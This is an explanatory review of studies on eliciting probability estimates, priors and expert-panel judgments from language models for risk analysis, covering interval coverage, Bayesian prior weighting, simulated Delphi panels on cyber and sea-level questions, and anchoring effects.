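### Intervals that miss most of the true values

The problem persisted in newer models. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions that each asked for an estimate and a 95% interval. One hundred questions came from each of four sources: NHANES, Glassdoor, a collection of national health statistics, and personality tests taken in different countries.

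The models' 95% intervals contained between 9% and 44% of the true values, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Even the best model's intervals missed about 56% of the true values, when they should have missed 5%. That is almost as often as the overconfident expert in the worked example of Cooke's method, whose 90% intervals missed six of ten true values and whose statistical accuracy was 0.002.

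Larger models gave better estimates. The median error was 16 to 21% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 23% for Claude Opus 4.5, but around 90% for Haiku. More reasoning effort did not consistently help. It cut GPT-5.2's median error from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, but made almost no difference to Opus. Across all the models, it widened the intervals without significantly improving coverage.

Some of the comparisons between effort levels are misleading because the models left questions unanswered. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner reached its token limit while still reasoning and gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions. Its median error on the rest was 6%, probably because they were easier, compared with 24% at high effort, when it answered every question.

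The models also gave percentages that were too low for common health conditions. Their median answer to the NHANES questions was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues report that the models beat a constant guess of 50% in 97.5% of cases when the true figure was below 20%, but in only 57.8% when it was above 50%. Part of that difference is expected, since any low guess beats 50% for a rare condition, so the medians are better evidence of a bias. If elicited failure probabilities had the same bias, a risk model that used them would be too optimistic.

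Yet Renda and colleagues found overestimation on questions from the same survey. The two studies tested different models and asked about different quantities. An analyst therefore can't assume that a language model will err in a known direction, or correct its errors by a fixed factor.

Web search did not help much either. In a small trial of four models at low effort, searching improved the answer in only 40% of matched comparisons. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's error fell by about half, but the comparison had only 32 questions and the difference was not statistically significant. Searching may have hurt because no web page contained the exact statistic, so the models relied on figures they found for other groups.

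Coverage was much better in a test based on news. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's silver supply shortfall. The models could search an archive of about 320,000 news articles, and the articles they could use as background were dated August 2025 or earlier. The 90% intervals covered 79.1% of the true values for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek V3.2, which came last.

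A human expert whose 90% intervals contain the true value only 80% of the time would usually pass Cooke's test. With ten seed questions, an expert's intervals can miss two true values and still earn the highest possible score, 0.83. Reliably detecting this shortfall takes about a hundred questions, which an analyst can easily put to a language model.

Some of the news questions were also easier than estimating a random subgroup's average. One was how many deaths the authorities would have confirmed by October 2025 from the Air India crash that June, and articles from the summer nearly gave the answer. The models did worse on large numbers, with most covering more than 80% of the true values between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. More reasoning effort mostly helped in this test, raising Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, although GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.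 All the models tended to give wider intervals where their estimates were worse, so the widths were a partial guide to accuracy even though the intervals were too narrow on average.

### The weight of an overconfident prior

An interval that is too narrow gives the prior too much weight against the data. For a Beta prior, that weight is the effective sample size, the sum of its two parameters. Call it n₀ and the prior's mean m. After k failures in n demands, the posterior mean is

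(n₀ × m + k) / (n₀ + n)

Suppose a language model puts a pressure sensor's failure probability at 0.01, and the sensor then fails in 5 of 100 test demands, a rate of 0.05. If the elicited prior is Beta(2, 198), n₀ is 200 and the posterior mean is 7/300, or 0.023. Beta(0.2, 19.8) has the same prior mean of 0.01, but its n₀ is only 20, so the posterior mean is 5.2/120, or 0.043.

The heavier prior also makes the result look more precise. Its 95% posterior interval runs from about 0.009 to 0.043 and excludes the failure rate observed in the tests. The lighter prior's interval runs from about 0.015 to 0.086. For a protection system with two independent sensors of this type, squaring the posterior means gives a failure probability of 0.0005 under the heavier prior and 0.0019 under the lighter one. This is more than a threefold difference, although both priors had the same best estimate.

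Tenfold differences in weight are realistic. A Beta prior's standard deviation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its weight, n₀, so Beta(2, 198) is only about three times narrower than Beta(0.2, 19.8). The best coverage Hobor and colleagues found for 95% intervals was 44%. If a model's errors follow a normal distribution, those intervals are 3.4 times too narrow, and a prior based on them gets about 11 times the weight it deserves. At 9% coverage, the intervals are 17 times too narrow and the weight is about 300 times too large.

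Giving the prior less weight, the obvious remedy, isn't always the cautious choice, because a lighter prior lets good results as well as bad ones move the estimate more. If the same 100 tests had shown no failures, the posterior mean would have been 0.0067 with the heavier prior and 0.0017 with the lighter one.

The analyst also cannot set n₀ to five just because the benchmark's priors were worth about five records. Five people's cholesterol readings give a fair idea of a group's average, but a sensor that fails once in 100 demands will nearly always show no failures in five, which reveals almost nothing about its failure rate. The right weight has to come from scores on similar quantities. Hobor and colleagues brought coverage close to 95% by widening the intervals several-fold, but they needed questions with known answers to work out how much to widen them.

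### Priors inside a fitted model

The most encouraging results come from tests of fitted models. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) used language models to set priors on the coefficients of linear models. A coefficient sets how much one input, such as a patient's blood pressure, raises or lowers the prediction. They gave the language model a description of the task and the names of the inputs, and asked for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient. They repeated this with 100 rephrasings of the request and mixed the 100 answers into one prior. The main experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

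The researchers tested the method on an artificial data set, four public medical ones and a private one from their own study of people living with dementia. The private set had only 371 labelled days from 78 people. Home sensors recorded their activity and sleep, and urine tests showed whether they had an infection. All three language models' priors predicted infection more accurately than a standard prior at every amount of data tested. With an elicited prior, about 15 labelled days were enough to match the standard prior's peak accuracy, which would shorten data collection by about 220 days.

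Capstick and colleagues estimated those 220 days from a single run of the study. They trained on random samples from a later part of it, then looked up how long it had taken to collect that many labels. The figure fairly illustrates the value of a good prior when each label needs a laboratory test. Eliciting the priors for all six data sets from GPT-4-turbo cost only $7.56.

Not every prior helped. GPT-4-turbo's prior for diagnosing an underactive thyroid was useful with few examples but so narrow that it limited the model's improvement as more were added. DeepSeek's prior for the progression of diabetes gave worse predictions than the standard prior, as did the priors from two small Llama models for infections and heart disease.

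The clearest case of false confidence came from the artificial data, where the true relationship was y = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃. GPT-3.5-turbo was told only that the relationship was linear, so it had no basis for guessing the coefficients. It still gave the first coefficient a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.12, which puts the true value of 2 more than 12 standard deviations from the mean. The elicited priors produced worse predictions than the standard prior.

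Memorisation is a concern with the public data sets. GPT-3.5-turbo could reproduce the first rows of the heart disease and breast cancer data exactly, but not randomly chosen rows. Capstick and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because they asked for coefficients, not rows. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, reply that hundreds of tutorials discuss these data sets and give the signs of the coefficients.

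Zou and Liu collected 1,434 house sales recorded in New York City between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after the language model's training had ended, so that it could not have memorised them. With 20 sales as training data, a prior from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reduced the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best conventional prior. The advantage fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100. The model may still have remembered that larger houses cost more, but users would want a prior to include that kind of general knowledge.

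Capstick and colleagues compared elicited priors mainly with a fixed standard prior, in which every coefficient has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A stronger conventional method, an adaptive prior, also centres the coefficients on zero but uses the data to set how far from zero they are likely to be. On the public diabetes data with 20 patients, a prior from Claude Opus 4.7 reduced the error by 13% compared with the fixed prior, but by only 0.8% compared with the adaptive one. Nearly all of the apparent gain therefore came from using the fixed prior as a weak baseline. Nobody has repeated this check on the private infection data.

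Zou and Liu then tested 18 further problems, chosen by a rule written in advance. With 20 observations, the elicited prior was better than the strongest conventional one on six problems, by 1.7 to 7.4%. It made little difference on eight and was worse on four, by 9 to 57%. They used only the small Gemini model, so a stronger model might do better. Two of the four failures were on artificial data sets. The language model saw only their descriptions, which did not match how the data had been generated.

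In another experiment from the same study, the researchers hid the names of the inputs. Claude Opus 4.7 then returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 every time, a much better response to missing information than GPT-3.5-turbo's. The study also tested three problems built from known formulas, such as the pressure drop along a pipe. Gemini gave every relevant coefficient the right sign and every irrelevant one a mean of exactly zero, but the sizes of the coefficients were inaccurate. Some of the error arises because the models tend to report an input's effect on its own, while a coefficient should describe its effect with the other inputs held fixed. For example, houses with more bedrooms tend to have higher prices, but an extra bedroom may add little among houses of the same floor area.

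The stated uncertainty was again the weakest part of the elicited priors. The 95% intervals covered between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the problem. Zou and Liu therefore tried keeping the language model's means but replacing its standard deviations with a width chosen from the data. On an air-quality data set where the original prior had increased the error by 17.5%, this reduced the increase to 4.3%. Where the elicited prior was already good, the change made predictions 0.5 to 2.5% worse.

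A mixture of the elicited prior and a vague one, weighted by how well each explains the data, gave better results and stayed within 7.5% of the best choice in all 40 external comparisons. Both methods need enough data to judge the prior. An analyst can learn little about how much weight a prior deserves from a single sensor's failure count, and would need test results from many similar components.

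### Filling the tables of a Bayesian network

Bayesian networks need many more probabilities than a linear model needs coefficients. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) took 80 published networks, kept their graphs and asked language models to fill in the probability tables. It scored each completed network by its divergence from the published one, which is zero when the two give identical probabilities.

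GPT-4o did best, and all five non-reasoning models beat a table in which every outcome is equally likely. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their ordinary counterparts. For seven of the eight models, asking about each outcome separately and rescaling the answers to add up to one worked better than asking for a whole row at once. Swapping the variables' names at random made the results barely better than random numbers, so the models were using the meaning of the questions.

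The researchers then combined the elicited probabilities with data. If the model gives outcome i a probability qᵢ and the data contain cᵢ cases of it, the combined estimate is

pᵢ = (α × qᵢ + cᵢ) / (α + Σ cⱼ)

This is the sensor's formula extended to several outcomes, where α is the prior's weight, measured in data points. The analyst sets α here, so the language model's own confidence doesn't affect it.

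GPT-4o's prior combined with 3 samples came closer to the published network than 30 samples did alone. Its advantage over a prior with equal probabilities was largest between 3 and 30 samples, and with 10,000 samples the data alone did best. The prior still helped at 1,000 samples, because unlikely combinations of causes rarely appear in the data, which leaves their rows in the probability tables almost empty. In a safety model, those rows can matter most. The row for a simultaneous failure of the power supply and its backup may come entirely from the prior, even when the analyst has collected a lot of data.

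Nafar and colleagues also tested whether better tables lead to better decisions, using nine classification tasks and graphs learned from data. With only 10 training examples, adding the prior raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. With all the training data, adding it raised the average only from 0.71 to 0.72.

The 80 networks are a weaker standard than a survey or a later event. If a language model's answer matches a published table, it matches what the network's builders believed, and they may have been wrong. The networks are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o write the variable descriptions from the original papers. They drew their samples from the published networks, and real data are often sparser and more biased.

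The language models beat the simple baselines on every network with four or five outcomes per variable except one, which predicts dust explosions in industrial plants. Nafar and colleagues warn that beating a table of equal probabilities does not qualify a model for safety-critical use, where they advise treating the elicited numbers as initial estimates.

### Event forecasts and interval estimates

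Language models have a much better record in forecasting contests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A gap that small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate benchmark, reached a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

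The contrast comes partly from the scoring. A tie shows only that bots did about as well as people, and both can be overconfident. Coverage measures how often intervals contain the true value. Three quarters of the human experts in the large collection of studies on Cooke's method also failed the method's test, so a language model could match many experts and still give intervals that are far too narrow.

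The systems tested also differ. Wilson compares the professionals with the ten best of 274 bots, and a team of all 274 was 12 points behind. Competitors build these bots around language models, often with news searches and several forecasts per question, and can adjust them after each season's results. Hobor and colleagues mostly asked a single model once, without search. They also used models from before 2026, while the summer's bots could use newer ones.

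The difference probably has more to do with the available information than with the question format. A question about the news comes with recent reports and past values of the same quantity, while a question about a random subgroup's average does not. Format may also contribute, since a yes/no forecast needs one number and an interval needs two bounds far from the best estimate. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Metaculus also asks numerical questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter.

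The results of Qin and Andriushchenko fit this explanation. Like Hobor and colleagues, they asked models for intervals, but their questions were about the news and the models could search articles. Coverage was far higher, though still below the target. Nobody has yet given the same models both kinds of question under the same conditions, and none of these interval studies included the strongest models of late 2026.

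A sensor's failure probability is more like the subgroup averages than a news event. Few articles report it, no crowd of forecasters estimates it, and it may take years to observe enough failures to show that an estimate was wrong.

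## Language-model panels compared with human expert panels

When researchers cannot yet check an estimate against data, they can still compare a language model's answer with those of human experts. Agreement with experts is weaker evidence than agreement with data, because most experts misjudge their own uncertainty and expert panels disagree with one another.

### Priors from six psychologists

Selby and colleagues made one of the first such comparisons in 2024. They took the human priors from a 2022 study by Angelika Stefan and colleagues, in which six psychology researchers described the effects they typically expect in their own specialisms. The researchers used the histogram method, assigning probabilities to a row of intervals to build a distribution. Selby and colleagues put similar questions to GPT-4 and to smaller models such as Mistral 7B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Some prompts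 told the model to answer as an expert or a conference of experts, others as a non-expert, and some mentioned the SHELF protocol.

For differences between groups, most models centred their priors on a small effect of 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, while GPT-4's prior was centred on about 0.5. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the psychologists'. GPT-4 gave a symmetric distribution with one peak, while the other models gave a lopsided "bathtub", which rises at both ends of the scale and so makes a near-perfect correlation more likely than a fairly strong one. Telling a model to answer as a specialist in a particular subfield had no noticeable effect. The psychologists also disagreed with one another. We can't tell from this comparison whose priors were better, because it included only six psychologists and there were no true values to check the priors against.

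Selby and colleagues also examined how much weight the priors carried. On 25 questions about proportions, in fields such as healthcare and marketing, the Llama models gave fairly weak priors and the GPT models gave consistently stronger ones. Mistral 7B occasionally returned a prior equivalent to more than 1,000 observations. The subject made no clear difference, so confidence seemed to depend more on the model than on its knowledge of the subject. In a separate test on December weather in 25 cities, a simple statistical model given only two observations, the fewest from which it could calculate a standard deviation, often outperformed the elicited prior.

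### Nine security experts and five simulated ones

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared human and simulated panels on a question closer to safety work. The question was how much AI would help criminals who attack small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Nine cybersecurity experts followed the IDEA protocol. The risk model had ten factors, such as the chance of breaking into a network and the number of criminal groups involved. For each factor, the experts saw a value for attackers without AI, then estimated the value for attackers whose AI could solve benchmark tasks up to each of five difficulty levels. Each expert gave up to 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. The simulated panel consisted of five instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different expert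 personas. Each instance answered once, because a second round had not significantly changed the quality of the estimates in early trials.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the human estimates, by up to 70%. Probabilities leave less room for disagreement because they cannot exceed 1, and the human experts' own estimates also varied less for probabilities than for quantities.

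The gaps in the quantity estimates matter because the risk model multiplies the factors. If one panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each half the other panel's, its estimate of total risk is one eighth as large. The human experts' answers implied much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts' answers, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. An analyst who compared only the probabilities would have missed this difference.

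The simulated experts also differed less from one another than the human experts did. Murray, Quarks and colleagues note that this could reflect real agreement or a lack of diversity among the personas. As the attackers' AI became more capable, the human panel's distribution of total risk, but not the simulated panel's, developed a longer tail of very large losses. One would expect a longer tail for capabilities that nobody has yet observed.

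Some of the simulated experts' answers were incoherent. The prompt stated that the attackers' AI could solve the named task and every easier one, so the estimated help to attackers should never fall as the task gets harder. For some factors it did fall, and as a result the total risk did not always rise with task difficulty. Murray, Quarks and colleagues suggest that the language model may have been judging how relevant each task was to the attack, or that their own ranking of the tasks may have been wrong. Neither explanation would make the lower answers consistent with the prompt. Murray, Quarks and colleagues add that the human experts saw all five tasks at once, which may have led them to give estimates that rose with difficulty.

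The human answers also had faults. One expert apparently overlooked the value for attackers without AI and gave a figure only a third as high. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, while others barely widened theirs.

SaferAI reports in its project summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, that the human study cost $10,000 and took eight weeks for a single attack scenario. It considers the agreement on probabilities reasonable but wants more validation before anyone relies heavily on simulated experts. It has not yet checked its risk models against real incidents.

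### The Scalable Delphi protocol

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, carried out the most thorough comparison so far. They automated the Delphi method, with language models in every role. The procedure has five steps:

1. The analyst describes the quantity and supplies a package of evidence.
2. Five instances of one language model, each with its own persona, separately return an estimate and a written rationale.
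3. Another instance, the mediator, summarises the estimates and the main arguments without attributing them to anyone or recommending a value.
4. Each panelist reads the summary and then revises or confirms its estimate.
5. The program averages the final estimates.

The personas for the cybersecurity questions included a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Changing the underlying model altered the answers more than changing the persona did. Lorenz and Fritz mainly used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. One complete run on five questions with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

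Language-model panels are also inexpensive to rerun. An analyst can remove a piece of evidence or reword a question and start again with panelists that have no memory of their earlier answers, which is impossible with people.

Lorenz and Fritz want to estimate quantities whose true values are unknown, so they look for tests that any reliable estimator must pass. A panel should be accurate on proxy tasks, which resemble the real question but have known answers, and its estimates should improve as it receives relevant evidence. They treat agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence.

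### Proxy tasks and the removal of evidence

For the proxy tasks, Lorenz and Fritz used published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks, which measure how often AI agents complete tasks such as exploiting a software flaw. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other results with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing rate. The benchmarks provided 73 such rates: 30 from BountyBench, 20 from Cybench and 23 from CyberGym.

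For the two main models, the correlation between estimated and true success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. A high correlation shows only that the estimates rise and fall with the true rates, so estimates that were all double the true rates could still have a correlation of 1. The errors were also small. On Cybench, they averaged 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus 4.1.

The Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast (lower is better), gives a fairer comparison with a simple rule. Predicting the overall success rate for every agent would have scored 0.163 across the three benchmarks, while the two models scored about 0.13. The open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well as those two.

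The panelists' ranges of plausible values were much less reliable than their estimates, containing the true success rate in only 39 to 80% of cases. In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Lorenz and Fritz required stated intervals to come close to their nominal coverage and called failure disqualifying. A "plausible range" has no exact nominal level, but ranges that miss at least a fifth of the true values are too narrow to use as 95% intervals. The language models that Hobor and colleagues tested on survey questions also gave ranges that were too narrow, and their best estimates were much less accurate than the panelists'.

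To see whether the panels used the evidence, Lorenz and Fritz removed parts of it. In the first version's results for Cybench, the correlation was close to zero or negative when the panel saw only unlabelled numbers, and above 0.85 when it also saw the names and descriptions of the agents and the benchmark. Knowing which agent was being scored helped more than knowing the benchmark. In one rationale, a panel member placed GPT-4o at about 30%, below two stronger models and above a weaker one.

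On BountyBench, the correlation was about 0.82 with only the unlabelled numbers and above 0.92 with full information. Averaging the other agents' results on the same type of task gave 0.79. Much of the success on this benchmark therefore required no knowledge of cybersecurity. For the other two benchmarks, the first version compared the panels with the average of all the other agents. Hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest, so that average always has a correlation of exactly −1 with the hidden number, and a panel's higher correlation is not evidence that it predicts well.

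The proxy tests did not cover the whole protocol. The 600 calls reported for each main model on BountyBench equal 30 hidden numbers times four evidence levels times five personas, so each persona answered once for each number at each evidence level, with no mediator or second round.

The proxy tasks are also an easier kind of question than the real ones. In a proxy task, the panel estimates a missing score in a table of similar cases, with higher and lower scores on either side. An analyst estimating how many criminal groups would take up ransomware if AI made it easier has no table of similar cases to work from.

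### Two human panels that disagreed

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies with language-model panels. The first, from *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), was a two-hour online workshop in which cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the help of AI. They considered five Cybench tasks in turn, each time assuming that the task was the hardest the AI could solve. The organisers told them that the chance without AI was 25%.

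The experts worked in two groups with the same material and procedure, yet the groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Part of the gap is probably due to the groups' small size, since one unusual opinion can move a small group's average a long way. Only seven of the nine experts who attended answered every question, and the organisers excluded two people's answers because of a misreading. The schedule was also tight, with 15 minutes for each task, including five for discussion.

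GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the higher human panel by 5.0 points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from the lower panel, so it agreed closely with only one of them. Opus 4.1 generally gave higher estimates than even the higher panel, by 12.8 points on average. All the panels also started from the same 25% and saw the same tasks, so some agreement was likely anyway.

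The language-model and human panels differed most on a task called Unbreakable, for which the language-model panels gave estimates of 51 to 61% and the human panels 30 to 39%. The experts had pointed out that the task was technically easier than the time human teams needed for it suggested. The language models may have treated the solving time as an accurate measure of difficulty.

### Attack counts and an ambiguous ransom question

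In the ransomware study, the second of the two, which had nine experts, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 also gave probabilities close to the human medians. Their estimates of quantities diverged from those medians, especially at the highest level of AI capability. The table gives the final medians at that level.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
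| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two medians gives a rough total of 12,000 attempts a year for the human panel, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 158,000 for Opus 4.1. In the original study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same developer as Opus, often estimated quantities well below the human estimates. The prompts differed, so the models may not be the only cause. As on the health survey questions, the direction of the disagreement was inconsistent.

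The rationales did not help explain the gap. Rationales from both language-model panels cited the same limits on the number of attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but the panels' estimates were very different. Lorenz and Fritz had another language model, GPT-5.5, label 1,862 human and simulated rationales for 11 patterns of reasoning. The patterns explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates beyond what the panel and the question explained.

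The rationales were more useful on a question that asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. According to the background sheet, 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000, so the average across all successful attacks is about $165,000. In each language-model panel, four of the five panelists started from $165,000. The human experts instead answered in terms of the $550,000 average for victims who pay. At the lowest level of AI capability, GPT-5.1's first-round median was $180,000 and the human experts' was $550,000.

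GPT-5.1's written rationales included the multiplication, which exposed the ambiguity. Opus 4.1's did not, and only its reasoning record showed that it had made the same choice. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask for the amount when a victim pays, every first-round estimate at the lowest level fell within 6% of $550,000. The right reading of the question depends on the rest of the risk model. If the model applies the 30% payment rate elsewhere, an answer based on $165,000 counts that rate twice and understates losses by a factor of more than three.

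The second round made the Opus 4.1 panel's result worse. One panelist had read the question as intended and estimated $575,000. The mediator noted in its summary that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, and this panelist cut its figure to $275,000 because the estimate was an outlier. The written rationales had not explained the two readings of the question, so the mediator had no argument to pass on. The GPT-5.1 panelist in the same position kept its estimate and suggested that the others were interpreting the question differently. In a human panel, a facilitator could have asked the outlier to explain their estimate.

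### Ice sheets and sea level

The third study was about sea-level rise. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published estimates from 22 specialists, elicited with Cooke's method, of how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to sea level. Lorenz and Fritz asked their panels for the same percentiles and compared the results with the answers of 14 of the specialists, giving every panelist equal weight.

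For 2050 under high warming, both language-model panels had a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still near half the human one, while Opus 4.1's no longer fell short of it and was 2.6 times GPT-5.1's. All three panels gave wider ranges for later years and greater warming, and the ranges extended further above the median than below it.

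Lorenz and Fritz also reran the GPT-5.1 panel with observations made after 2018. These showed each ice sheet adding only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres more than the earlier trend implied, which was within the margin of error. The panel's medians fell by 11 to 28%. The median for 2300 under high warming, for example, fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that a change of this size is right, and it may well be too large, since a few years of observations close to the trend reveal little about 2300. A human panel would have had to reconvene to update its estimates.

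Across the three studies, the language models' estimates were close to the human medians when a known starting value was nearby, and grew farther from them as the questions required more extrapolation.

### Experts as a standard of accuracy

Agreement with experts is evidence of accuracy only if the experts are accurate, and they can be badly wrong about the effects of AI. Jackson and colleagues expect that measuring how much AI helps attackers may eventually require experiments with recruited participants. The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial of this kind in biology in 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models while attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus.

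In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how novices would do in a wet-lab trial with either language models or the internet alone. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, or about four people, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 17 virologists were the least accurate forecasters, with a median of 40%, while the superforecasters' median was 16%. The forecaster groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain. A language-model panel whose median matched the virologists' would have overestimated the completion rate by about 35 percentage points.

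Language models learn from text written by experts, so when a model panel agrees with a human expert panel, the two may share a mistake. Two experts trained on the same flawed textbook would agree for the same reason.

Lorenz and Fritz reply that they treat human estimates as a reference rather than the truth, and that their case rests mainly on the proxy tasks and the response to evidence. This defence is reasonable for questions that resemble the proxy tasks, but weaker for distant extrapolations, where the proxy tasks offer little guidance and the language models and experts disagree most.

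### Whether the models had seen the answers

A language model could match a human panel by recalling the panel's results from its training data. Lorenz and Fritz chose most of their tests to avoid this. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024 and Opus 4.1's in January 2025, before both human studies on cyberattacks and two of the three benchmarks were published.

Cybench is older, so they checked in two ways whether the models had memorised its results. They first asked the models to recall each agent's success rate without any other information. The average error was 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.1, about four times its error on the proxy task, and 13.4 points for Opus 4.1, about three times its error. They then repeated the proxy task with only the agents whose results had appeared after each model's training ended. The errors rose slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points, but chance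 could explain the increases. Memorisation therefore seems to explain little of the accuracy on the proxy tasks.

The ice-sheet study was published years before either model's training ended, and Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that they cannot rule out memorisation. But a model repeating the published medians would not have given half the human value for 2050. Memorisation will be harder to avoid with newer models, whose training data may include all three human studies. Testing them fairly will require new human panels, or at least panels with unpublished results.

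### Matching averages and missing disagreement

Two panels can have the same average estimate but express very different amounts of uncertainty. Suppose five human experts put the failure probability of a type of pressure sensor at 0.002, 0.003, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.03, and five simulated experts all give 0.01. Both averages are 0.01. Now suppose a protection system fails only if two of these sensors both fail, and that the failures are independent for any given failure probability. The simulated panel's estimate for the system is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. For the human panel, the analyst must square each expert's answer before averaging, because both sensors share the same unknown failure probability. This gives about 0.0002, twice the simulated panel's estimate. The disagreement raises the estimated risk because the expert who said 0.03 might be right.

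Simulated panels seem to understate disagreement. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz's measure of the spread within a panel fell between rounds from 0.73 to 0.55 for the human experts and from 0.49 to 0.19 for Opus 4.1. For GPT-5.1, it was only 0.10 before the panelists had seen any feedback and 0.08 afterwards.

Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that the spread within a panel shows where disagreement is greatest but not how large it is, and that mediation narrows the spread further. They recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by the disagreement between different base models. Comparing models would have given a clear warning about the number of criminal groups, where GPT-5.1's median was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. But it would have given no warning about the ice sheets in 2050, because both models had medians of about 65 millimetres when the specialists' median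 was 120.

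## Experiments on anchoring, wording and coherence

A researcher can find faults in a language model's answers without knowing the truth or consulting a human panel. One test is to change the question in a way that shouldn't affect the answer and see whether the answer changes. Another is to ask several related questions and check whether the answers obey the rules of probability. An estimate that passes these tests may still be inaccurate, but a failure means that part of the estimate came from how the analyst asked.

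### Irrelevant numbers in the prompt

Researchers measure anchoring by comparing the answers that follow a high number with those that follow a low one:

index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the answers move as far as the anchors do. In Tversky and Kahneman's rigged-wheel experiment, it was 20/55, or 0.36.

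Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven language models this way. They asked each model whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, such as 2,500, and then asked for its own estimate. Over 60 questions, the average anchoring index was 0.34 for GPT-4o, 0.28 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and about 0.6 for several small models. Human studies typically find 0.4 to 0.6. The models' figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers took the absolute value of the index for each question, so random movement away from the anchor also counted as anchoring.

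A second test used numbers unrelated to the question. For example, the prompt might mention that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then ask for the weight of a pelican. The researchers counted an effect if the answers changed by more than 20% on average and the change was statistically significant. They found an effect on 13% of the questions for GPT-4o and 5% for Qwen3-235B, but on 67.5% for a Llama model with one billion parameters.

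An irrelevant number has almost no effect on some models from late 2026, at least on questions they can already answer. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 50 factual questions with anchors that were too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. One version of the prompt attributed the anchor to a random-number generator, and another attributed it to a reliable reference source. The table gives the average index on a logarithmic scale, with 95% intervals for the random number. The last column gives the share of questions in a trial set that each model could already answer.

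| Model | Random number | "Reliable source" | Answers known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 | 15% |

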